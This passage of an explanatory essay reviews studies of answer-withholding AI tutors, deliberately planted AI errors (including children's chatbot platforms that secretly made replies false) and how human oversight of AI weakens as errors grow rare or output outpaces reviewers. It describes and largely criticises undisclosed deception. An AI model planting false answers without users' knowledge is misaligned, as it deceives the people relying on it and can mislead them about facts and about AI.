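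*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 with 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Each instructor proposed an AI tool for their course, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce their tools immediately or wait a term. They compared each class's exam scores with those from earlier terms under the same instructor, and checked whether scores had improved more in the classes with the new tools.

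Students in the AI classes scored higher than the comparison classes on supervised exams taken without AI. The gain was 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted as one observation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51) and 0.32 when the researchers used individual scores (0.06 to 0.59). A gain of 0.26 would lift an average student above about 60 per cent of the comparison group. The smaller figure is probably safer, because the individual scores leave out students in the AI classes who didn't agree to share their data but leave out no one in the comparison classes for that reason.

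Both intervals almost reach zero, so the real gain could be very small. The analysis of exam scores covers only 44 of the 67 classes taught during the trial. The researchers excluded, for example, classes whose instructor or curriculum had changed and two that had hardly used their AI tools. They excluded ten more because students might have used AI in the exams. Excluding those ten makes sense for a study of unaided performance, but the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

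The cause of the gain is also unclear. Nineteen classes had coaching agents that asked questions and 18 had tutors for practice and exam preparation, but others had simulations, role play or tools for finding course material. The average class combined three of these purposes. Most instructors made students attempt problems and explain their reasoning before getting answers, so the result is encouraging for that approach, but the trial was too small to compare designs. Getting the assistant to withhold answers was sometimes difficult. One instructor rewrote the assistant's instructions several times, but it still answered the discussion questions.

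Oreopoulos and colleagues tested an AI tutor that avoided giving answers with over 6,000 pupils in Tennessee. All the pupils used the same mathematics software, with videos, feedback and worked solutions, and half also had the tutor. In the first exercise, pupils with the tutor completed about one question fewer than the others and spent about 1.6 minutes longer per question. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right.

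Some pupils also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so copying one answer wasn't enough. Among these pupils, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later on a question about material from the first exercise. That difference was only marginally significant, and there was essentially no difference on material they hadn't practised. The gain looks small beside those from the universities, but these pupils were compared with others who had good software, not just ordinary lessons.

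### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to decide first may also make them less likely to follow wrong advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people choosing how to change meals. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, others had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these groups relied less on wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction would tend to reject the most effective ones.

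Later results are less encouraging. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion did not keep people from following wrong suggestions. In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, it was not enough to teach them.

*Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance* (Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 356 online workers, some of whom solved a mathematics problem and then refined their solution with a chatbot. They did not perform significantly differently with the chatbot from people given other guidance or none, but refining their own solutions fostered trust in it. By contrast, in the course that used a small, error-prone model, students who had to think before consulting the model ended up trusting it less. Perhaps people who have made their own attempt can better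 judge whether the assistant deserves their trust, but neither study tested this.

### The learning modes that companies offer

The large AI companies now build some of these techniques into their chatbots. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT that asks guiding questions, gives hints and quizzes users instead of answering outright. At launch, it was the ordinary model with special instructions, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour. The company's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, still warns that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer.

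Google introduced a similar mode for Gemini a week later. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) describes it as breaking problems into steps and adapting explanations to the learner. Anthropic's learning mode for Claude asks "the questions that help you find the answers yourself", according to *Navigating AI in education together*. Anthropic first offered it to universities and later to everyone, as Engadget reported in *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Programmers can also write parts of the code themselves, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude's new 'learning modes' take on ChatGPT's Study Mode*.

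Much of the evidence on these modes comes from the companies that sell them. In OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), more than 300 college students prepared for two exams, some with study mode and others with Google Search and YouTube but no AI. Students with study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics. Some of them lost study time to technical problems in neuroscience, where scores did not clearly differ between the groups. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the results don't show that asking questions works better than giving answers.

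OpenAI argues that exam scores are too narrow a measure and has developed its own measures. *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a post on a Durham University site, expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. This concern is fair for future studies, but the microeconomics result doesn't depend on the new measures.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the company's larger and longer trial in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, 48 mathematics classes with 1,763 pupils either continued as usual or used Guided Learning in half of their lessons. An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Pupils in the Guided Learning classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others (confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488).

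Gemini asked guiding questions in about three-quarters of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2 per cent. But the pupils also worked in pairs, and their teachers set the goals, wrote opening questions and led a discussion afterwards, so the gain should be attributed to this whole way of teaching. Pupils who were already good at mathematics benefited more, which fits the advice in Microsoft's (2025) evidence review that students master the basics of a subject before using generative AI.

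### Do people leave the mode on?

Users can turn study mode off mid-conversation, and students can easily switch Guided Learning back to direct answers, as McKay notes in *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race*. In Education Next's *11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive*, an eleventh-grader describes using the ordinary chatbot for speed in familiar topics and a tutoring version when stuck. This division is sensible, but it requires a student who wants to learn and can tell when they need help.

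In *AI at School*, Bastani says that very good students sometimes improve with such tools, but that most students just want to complete the assignment. In Sierra Leone, 69 per cent of pupils reached the requested 12 hours of use, although Google had expected low use because voluntary take-up of new educational tools is often around 5 per cent. Teachers had built the sessions into lessons, so the high use doesn't show that pupils would choose the mode at home. In the university trial, one instructor found that some students used the AI a lot while the rest used it once.

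People may also abandon a useful mode because the effort makes them feel they are failing. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students in active classes learned more than those in lectures but felt they had learned less. The Turkish pupils made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much the hints had helped them. Students' impressions would therefore be a poor basis for deciding whether to keep the mode on.

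One solution is to take the decision away from the learner. Parents can schedule hours in which a teenager's new ChatGPT conversations start in study mode, and some universities can require it for regular conversations. But students can still open another chatbot. The Tennessee software instead gave pupils a reason to want the help, since they had to solve the next question themselves.

### Compared with showing mistakes

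Tutors that withhold answers seem to have a better record on learning than erroneous examples. The gains of about a quarter of a standard deviation in Sierra Leone and at the universities are nearly twice the average benefit of erroneous examples (0.136). But those trials compared AI with ordinary teaching, while the research on erroneous examples compared them with other useful exercises. Tutors that withheld answers brought little or no lasting gain over a textbook in Turkey or good software in Tennessee. None of these researchers directly compared such a tutor with one that exposes its errors.

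Both approaches can take extra time. Pupils in Tennessee worked more slowly with the AI tutor, and learners whose mathematics feedback was always wrong spent longer on their problems than those who had no feedback. Kestin's physics tutor took less time than a class, though.

An assistant that holds back the answer has a clear advantage in accuracy because it doesn't have to say anything false, but its hints can still be wrong. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) found no significant difference between what people learned from ChatGPT's hints and from human tutors' hints. According to Oreopoulos and colleagues, though, a person had to check ChatGPT's hints first. Newer tutors need less correction. The assessment company No More Marking describes one that questioned pupils and made errors in only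 0.14 per cent of its messages.

Users' willingness to take part seems to depend more on the setting than on the method. The Auckland students who repaired planted bugs earned course credit and found the exercise useful, and the pupils in Sierra Leone were enthusiastic about lessons with Gemini. Someone with a deadline and no teacher would probably find either approach irritating.

A pupil who learns about slopes from an accurate tutor should be able to see that y = 2x + 7 is wrong, but gets no practice in doubting answers the tutor presents as correct. Most of the Berlin students who had only heard a warning missed the aid's first failure, even though they had learned to find faults by hand.

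## Should an assistant ever make mistakes on purpose?

An assistant that occasionally made errors on purpose would give such a pupil something to doubt, but it would also tell the pupil something false when it had the right answer. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what users know about the errors and when they find out.

A teacher who plants errors can announce them in advance, for instance by telling pupils that one of five worked solutions contains a mistake, or can reveal them later. If nobody ever reveals an error, a pupil who missed it goes on believing something false.

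| Planted errors | Honesty | Consent | Harm to people who miss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in advance | Users know that some answers are false | Users can refuse the exercise | Little, if they get the right answer at the end |
| Revealed afterwards | The errors mislead users for a while | Users can agree in general terms beforehand | Depends on what they do before the correction |
| Never revealed | The errors mislead users for good | Users can't agree to something they don't know about | As much as from natural errors |

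An assistant that plants errors has to tell users beforehand that some of its mistakes will be deliberate. A notice that an AI is likely to make mistakes, like the one the Auckland programming students read, prepares people for errors but lets them assume that every error is an accident. Users don't need to know when an error is coming, though. Someone could agree in January that the assistant will test them with planted errors a few times before the summer. That is weaker consent than agreeing to a particular exercise, but it is probably good enough for an adult who can opt out at any time.

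Defences of deliberate errors that are never revealed are hard to find. People can't learn much from such errors, because a wrong answer helps them learn only if the right one follows.

### Two studies with children

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 115 pupils, from second-graders to 18-year-olds, built their own chatbots. Pupils wrote a purpose, a personality and some rules for the chatbot, tried it out and revised it. Whenever they sent it a message, another AI model graded how clear, specific and consistent their instructions were. If any grade was low, the platform rewrote the chatbot's reply to be just as fluent but materially wrong. Pupils could stop the rewriting only by making their instructions good enough, and nothing in the interface showed that it was on.

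Parents gave written consent for the research, and the pupils agreed to take part. But all pupils did the same activities whether or not they had consented, so those who refused were apparently still given the false answers.

The pupils did learn that chatbots make things up. The older groups had lessons on spotting such errors, and could press a button to have a second model check a reply. They also wrote down errors they found in each other's chatbots. But the paper doesn't report what share of the planted falsehoods they caught, or mention anyone telling them that some of the errors were deliberate.

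In surveys, the middle and high school pupils rated their own awareness of AI errors, and their ratings rose by a little over half a point on a five-point scale. The workshops had no control group, so the lessons alone could have caused the increase.

The survey has another problem. One middle-schooler, whose chatbot had been making a lot of things up, added a rule telling it to double-check its information and said that this helped a lot. The rule may have helped, but better instructions also made the platform stop falsifying replies, so the pupil may have mistaken a feature of this platform for a fact about chatbots. The survey then counted agreement that prompts affect a chatbot's errors as a sign of awareness. Prompts do affect ordinary chatbots' errors to some extent, but these pupils had seen an exaggerated version of the effect. Secretly planted errors can therefore mislead people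 about the AI system as well as about the subject.

Five of the chatbots the middle-schoolers designed gave wrong answers on purpose. One pupil called both an accurate chatbot and a deliberately wrong one "pretty trustworthy" because each did what it was meant to do. That view is sensible for the person who designed the chatbot, but a classmate who asked it for homework help might disagree.

Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *If My Toy Could Talk*, describe a workshop with 76 children aged 7 to 9. These children were probably also the youngest group in the other study. Each child brought in a toy, such as a stuffed animal, and set up a chatbot to speak as that toy. The class read *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, and the children asked their toys about it. On the third day of the second week, the platform began to change details in some replies, so a toy might say that the caterpillar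 ate five apples instead of three. Immediately afterwards, the children had a lesson called "AI Mistake Detectives", in which they looked things up in the book, repeated their questions and asked the toys to explain their answers.

This is much easier to defend. The lesson prepared the children for mistakes, they could check the number of apples in a book, and nothing important depended on it. But the lesson was about mistakes that AI makes, and the paper doesn't mention anyone telling the children that some of these were deliberate.

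In the chat records, Xiao and colleagues found 58 episodes in which a toy didn't behave as a child expected. Seven of these concerned facts, and the children corrected the toy every time. One child, whose toy denied that the caterpillar had eaten anything on Thursday, accused it of lying and demanded the truth. These episodes don't show how often children notice errors, because a child who believed a false statement would have left no such episode in the records. The toys also ran on a small language model that could make its own mistakes, and the count doesn't separate these from mistakes planted on purpose.

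The children usually argued with the toy. Only better settings would have stopped the planted errors, but the children changed the settings and tested the toy again in just three of the 58 episodes.

At least 19 of the children reversed the exercise by telling the toy something false. For example, one said the caterpillar had eaten two pears on Wednesday, when it had eaten them on Tuesday. The toy objected, and the child later tried the same false claim again. A child who does this on purpose has to know the right answer and judge the toy's reply. This is good practice in checking, and no adult has to deceive the child.

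### Fictional weapons in airport luggage

Airports have used planted signals in real work for more than 20 years. The technology, threat image projection, adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe what the screener sees next:

- If the screener misses the fictional threat, a message says so after a set time.
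- If the screener spots it, a message confirms that it was fictional.
- If the screener raises an alarm when there was no fictional threat, a message says that too, so the screener knows that the suspicious object is really in the bag.

The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about people who monitor radar screens or inspect factory products.

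Screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people who rarely see a target become more inclined to say that it isn't there. Threat image projection shows screeners fictional threats, which makes targets more common and provides feedback that screeners would otherwise rarely get. This is a good reason to expect them to miss fewer threats, but it is difficult to confirm because real bombs are so rare. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how airports use the technology to measure screeners' performance, mostly on fictional threats. Schwaninger and Wales report better detection after a year of computer-based training, but that training is separate from threat image projection, so the improvement is little evidence that projection works.

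If the technology works by making screeners quicker to suspect a bag, they will probably also search more harmless bags. Airports can accept that because a missed bomb is much worse than a needless search. The same trade-off would make no sense for someone using an AI assistant to write emails.

The scores also have weaknesses as a measure of staff performance. A screener who catches eight of ten fictional threats may be no better than one who catches six, and Hofer and Schwaninger recommend using aggregated data when assessing individuals. Scores can also depend on the software that blends the threats into images of bags. In a test of two programs, 12 screeners found more threats blended by the airport method than by the training method. Screeners might partly learn to recognise objects that look pasted in, just as programmers might learn the style of planted bugs.

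Airport screening is also a weaker precedent than it looks because a screener who misses a fictional gun doesn't let a real one through. The fictional gun exists only on the screen and is gone before anyone can act on it. If an assistant plants a wrong figure in a report and the user misses it, the figure stays in the report. To copy the airports, an assistant would have to keep the correct answer and restore it before the user could act on the false one.

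### What 50 planted errors cost

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are naturally wrong, and its designers plant errors in another 50. Users catch 15 per cent of errors, which was about the rate at which Li and colleagues' statistics learners reported them. They then catch 7 or 8 of the planted errors and miss about 42. The table shows how many errors remain under different assumptions:

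| | Share of errors caught | Planted errors left | Natural errors left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 15% | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Planted, never revealed | 15% | 42.5 | 17 | 59.5 |
| Planted, never revealed, users more alert | 30% | 35 | 14 | 49 |
| Planted, corrected immediately | 15% | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Planted, corrected immediately, users more alert | 30% | 0 | 14 | 14 |

If nobody reveals the planted errors, users are worse off even if the experience makes them twice as good at catching errors. To get back to 17 remaining errors, they would have to catch a share c of all 70 such that:

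70 × (1 − c) = 17

This gives c = 0.76, five times the original rate. None of the experiments on seeing automation fail gives reason to expect such an increase from a few secret errors, especially if users never find out about them.

With immediate correction, any improvement in alertness is a net gain, but a small one. Doubling the share of errors that users catch saves them from three natural errors in 1,000 answers, and a delay in the correction can easily cancel that. The more alert users miss 35 planted errors. If they act on one in ten of these before they see the correction, they act on 3.5 false answers, slightly more than the three natural errors they avoid.

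People may also start to doubt correct answers. If they check 5 per cent of the 930 correct ones, they do about 47 needless checks.

The 15 per cent figure is a rough guide, since people sometimes notice an error without reporting it. The sums also give all errors equal weight, although some do more harm than others. A student who misses a planted mistake in a practice question about drug doses reads the correction and may feel foolish. If a doctor misses the same mistake while treating someone, the patient may get the wrong dose before any correction appears. A correction also comes too late for a lawyer who has already sent an invented precedent to the court.

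Difficult professional work is also where people are likely to miss the most errors. According to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), medical trainees were 55 per cent accurate at detecting AI hallucinations, and only 44.2 per cent in complex clinical cases. A hospital could train them by planting errors in old cases whose outcomes are known. This would be harder to do safely with current patients, who have not agreed to be used for teaching and aren't covered by the doctor's consent.

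### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, calls for models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they doubt, according to Newsroom America's summary. An assistant that secretly replaces a right answer with a wrong one is untruthful about both what it knows and what it does. If it tells the user about the planted errors, it is truthful about what it is doing.

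The passages that Mowshowitz quotes count against reading the Spec's commitment to human agency as permission to plant errors for the user's own good. A model may consider what users would want if they thought about it longer, and may help them reflect, but it must not treat its guess about their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. It can therefore offer a programmer a debugging exercise, but it can't slip a bug into the code on the assumption that the programmer would be grateful.

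Another rule in the new text requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. This precaution is useful here because a question that reads like a textbook exercise may concern a real patient.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out even white lies, but it makes an exception for "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or speaking as a character. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz makes a similar exception for falsehoods that everyone has agreed to, such as lies between players in the board game Diplomacy. By this reasoning, Claude could hide three mistakes in a proof if a student asked it to, but not if the student had only asked for a proof.

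Both documents therefore support giving a correct answer, and perhaps offering practice, to someone who only wants the result. That person would presumably endorse relying on the assistant, which is the constitution's test for acceptable reliance. Someone who wants to learn has more reason to accept planted errors, but hasn't necessarily agreed to false answers and might prefer hints, so the assistant should ask first.

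When a school builds the tutor, it is less clear who should agree to planted errors. The Model Spec lets developers direct an application within OpenAI's limits, and lets users direct the model within the limits set by both. A school could therefore have the tutor plant errors for all its pupils, and a pupil who dislikes the exercise may be unable to opt out. Schools already make pupils do exercises they dislike, so this seems acceptable if teachers tell pupils what the tutor is doing and correct every error.

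These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals.

### Is it worth it?

Unlike hints and good explanations, planted errors help a company estimate how many errors its staff miss, because it knows how many it planted. Suppose the staff catch 40 of 50 planted errors and also find 8 natural ones. If the natural errors are about as hard to spot, the staff probably caught 80 per cent of those too, so there were about 10 and they missed two. A company that never plants errors may not be able to tell whether a low number of error reports means that its assistant is excellent or that its staff have stopped checking.

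Designers can also choose when planted errors occur and make sure that the first one is harmless, which they can't do with an assistant's natural errors. Failures in training made the Berlin students more alert, but an assistant that is almost always right gives people few such experiences.

But most of the benefit is available without putting false answers into anyone's work. A company can test its staff on old documents with known errors. A teacher can hand out examples that contain errors, or set questions that pupils can't answer by copying. Nobody has yet shown that planting errors in an assistant's output improves unaided performance more than these alternatives.

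Planting errors in ordinary work may also make unintended ones more dangerous. Someone who knows that the assistant sometimes errs on purpose may take a strange answer for another test and not report it. Airports avoid this by telling screeners after every alarm whether the threat was fictional. An assistant could do the same, but only if its designers kept a record of every planted error and the software immediately checked each report against it.

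An assistant should therefore make mistakes on purpose only in exercises that users know about, and should correct every mistake before users leave the exercise. Even the airport method is hard to justify in live medical or legal work, because one failure to restore the correct answer could do more harm than years of extra vigilance would prevent.

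## What happens to human oversight as AI errors become rarer?

As AI systems improve, the people who oversee them see fewer errors and get less practice at catching them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem for industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator, including the rare situations that nobody knew how to automate. The operator must handle these after long periods of watching a machine work, with less practice than someone who ran the plant by hand every day. Bainbridge concluded that the systems that fail least often may need the best-trained operators.

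### Twenty errors, then one

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 of an assistant's answers each month, catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly doubts 2 per cent of the right ones. The table compares an assistant that is wrong 2 per cent of the time with one that is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time:

| In 1,000 answers | 2% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 1 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 0.8 |
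| Errors missed | 4 | 0.2 |
| Correct answers doubted | about 20 | about 20 |
| Share of doubts that are justified | 45% | 4% |

Nearly half of the reviewer's doubts turn out to be justified with the weaker assistant, but only about one in 26 with the better one. The better assistant also makes no errors in more than a third of months. After a few such months, the reviewer has good reason to stop doubting.

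Less checking may be fine. Even if the reviewer stops checking altogether, only one error gets through with the better assistant, compared with four with the weaker assistant and an attentive reviewer. A patient whose treatment depended on the answers would be right to prefer the better assistant.

But this assumes that the amount of work stays the same. If the better assistant produces 20,000 answers a month, it makes 20 errors again, and a reviewer with time for 1,000 answers will come across one of them. An update or an unfamiliar kind of question might also push the error rate back up to 2 per cent. By then, a year of finding few errors will have convinced the person who is supposed to notice that checking is a waste of time.

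### Where the best models still fail

The best models of late 2026 are very reliable on easy questions, but not yet reliable enough for people to ignore their errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try.

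The questions came in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this stricter measure.

These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because each question had already drawn a wrong answer from at least one model during development. People working alone with pen and paper got 91 per cent of the original questions right. That figure overstates their accuracy, because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people could solve.

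For an overseer, where errors occur may matter more than how many there are. Across 19 types of question, models tended to do well on the types that people found hard. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. A reviewer who concentrates on the questions that seem hard will therefore often look where there are few errors. Many errors are also small. In 40 per cent of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

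Asking a model the same question again may not help. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on one try and had a 97.9 per cent chance of being right at least once in four tries. Almost all of its errors were on questions it got wrong every time.

### More code than people review

Even when errors are rare in each piece of work, the total can be more than reviewers can catch. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes become part of the product. Ten months later, each developer was producing about twice as many.

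The company as a whole had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. On those figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

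Reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the changes (21 per cent, down from 39). The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have read some of those carefully. But if comments are a fair guide, they got about as much practice at close reading as before, while approving more code that they hadn't read closely.

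He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The reviewers may have been right to relax, but these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that works but will be hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which is a keen adopter of AI.

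AI developers face the same problem with research on AI itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. The paper quotes an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

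Mathematical research has a version of this problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them, and the organisers worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers. STOC therefore requires every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. The *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes with the author visible, and allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

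AI can help prepare the slides, so a determined author could probably rehearse a convincing talk without understanding much. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. Still, the rule requires authors to demonstrate their understanding separately, because a correct paper no longer proves it.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the text that the European Commission publishes, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include, for example, software that screens job applicants. The people in charge must be able to:

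- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it isn't working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

None of this is binding yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the rules to these dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow weren't ready.

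The AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is unusual, and a regulator would find it hard to enforce because a company can prove that it printed a warning in the manual but can hardly prove that an employee remembered it months later. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide the systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness may not be enough either, since most of the students in the life-support study who had only heard a warning missed the aid's first failure.

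The law doesn't explicitly require overseers to keep the skill. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, also on the European Commission's site, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The article doesn't mention practice without the system, or tests of what people can do unaided. Its wording is open to two readings. A lawyer could argue that a doctor who can no longer find growths without AI lacks the competence to oversee a system that finds them, and the hospital could reply that the doctor is fully qualified and has completed the manufacturer's course.

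The Act has a separate rule on AI literacy, which lawmakers relaxed in 2026. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies must still support their employees' AI literacy, but no longer have to guarantee that each employee reaches a certain level. The rule would do little to preserve a skill, because it concerns knowledge of AI rather than of the task. Bodkin and colleagues mention stricter rules that certify the knowledge of nuclear operators, although the science behind a reactor is much better understood than the workings of an AI model.

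### Does an overseer need the underlying skill?

People have given up many skills without much regret. Few engineers can work out a square root by hand, and this has not made bridges worse. If AI writes code more reliably than people do, people may also give up writing loops without much regret. Preserving a skill for oversight may also be pointless if people will soon be unable to check the strongest systems, however much they practise.

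Where AI is about as dependable as a calculator, the comparison with calculators is a good one, and requiring people to keep the old skill would waste their time. But calculators became trustworthy partly because they fail so rarely and predictably that users hardly need to know when to doubt them. Kelly and colleagues found that even the best models fail on some questions that a child could answer, which makes it difficult to say in advance where people can safely forget how to do the work.

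The second part of the objection is harder to answer. A programmer who stays in practice can find a faulty loop but can't read everything that a thousand AI agents write overnight. If oversight consisted only of people reading the output, it would fail no matter how skilled they were.

One reply is that overseers need to be able to judge evidence more than they need to be able to do the work. They have to know what a test covers, whether the data support the conclusion, and which results are too good to be true. A manager can reject a report that draws on the wrong customers without being able to write a better one. This is plausible, but judging evidence usually requires some knowledge of the subject. The beginners in Li and colleagues' statistics experiment had a textbook and a search engine and still missed most of the chatbot's errors. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers who used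 AI did especially badly on debugging questions, which suggests that people who delegate work can also miss out on learning how to check it.

Overseers seem to need some skill at the task, though perhaps much less than an expert has. To reject the loop that runs past the last row, a reviewer has to understand what an array is and think of trying a small one, but doesn't have to write C quickly or remember its punctuation. An overseer's training could skip fluency in writing code and concentrate on understanding and testing it.

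Checking tools are another way to get past the limits of human reading, but someone has to judge the tools. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks that confirmed the result. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so mathematicians don't have to follow the steps to know that they are valid. They still have to confirm that the definitions and the final statement mean what they are supposed to mean, which takes far less reading but requires a good deal of mathematics.

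Most work has no equivalent of Lean, and the checker is often another AI model. If an assistant gets 2 per cent of its answers wrong and a second model catches 90 per cent of those errors, 0.2 per cent of all answers are wrong and undetected. But if the second model cannot detect half of the errors because it would have made them itself, and catches 90 per cent of the rest, the figure rises to 1.1 per cent.

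There is some evidence that different models tend to fail on the same cases. In Kelly and colleagues' test, when at least three models failed on a group of variants, 61 per cent of the failures were on a single variant, compared with the 43 per cent expected if each model's failures were random. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. These models came from three rival companies, so using a second company's AI to check the first isn't a complete solution. Someone still has to test the checker on cases with known answers and recognise the kinds of error it misses.

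A few well-trained people might be enough for this, just as a few inspectors are enough for lifts. Bodkin and colleagues propose a system like this for AI companies. Independent auditors would choose important pieces of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain the work without AI. Between them, those people would need to thoroughly understand its design, how the code behaves and how they produced the work. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. If they failed, development of that work would stop until they could show they understood it, and repeated failures could block releases.

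Auditing a sample of work can reveal common problems but will usually miss rare ones. Suppose auditors examine 30 out of 1,000 pieces of work. If the people responsible don't understand one piece in ten, the auditors have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one of those. If a single piece contains a disastrous error, they have a 3 per cent chance of picking it. A company could therefore use the audits to find out whether its staff still understand their work, but not as a replacement for checks on the work itself.

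The auditors might also make everyone else more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But nobody has yet shown that these audits work in an AI company. The company would also have to accept delays that its competitors might not.

Relying on a few experts also raises the question of where the next ones will come from, since today's experienced reviewers learned by doing work that assistants now do. In research cited by He and colleagues, AI-written code left maintenance to a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. A company can rely on that pool for some years before it notices a problem, and training replacements will then take years more.

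### Practice without the machine

An organisation that wants people to keep a skill can schedule time for them to use it. Aviation is the usual model. Airline pilots regularly use simulators to practise emergencies, such as engine failures, that most of them will rarely or never face in the air. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because it was concerned that pilots relied too much on automation.

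In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested which skills pilots lose by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these tasks.

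The experiment was small, and it didn't compare pilots who had scheduled practice with pilots who had none. But it suggests that practice should include noticing when something is wrong, because that ability may fade while an hour of steering by hand maintains a skill that would have lasted anyway. The equivalent for a programmer would be to spend the hour working out without AI why a program fails, instead of typing out familiar code.

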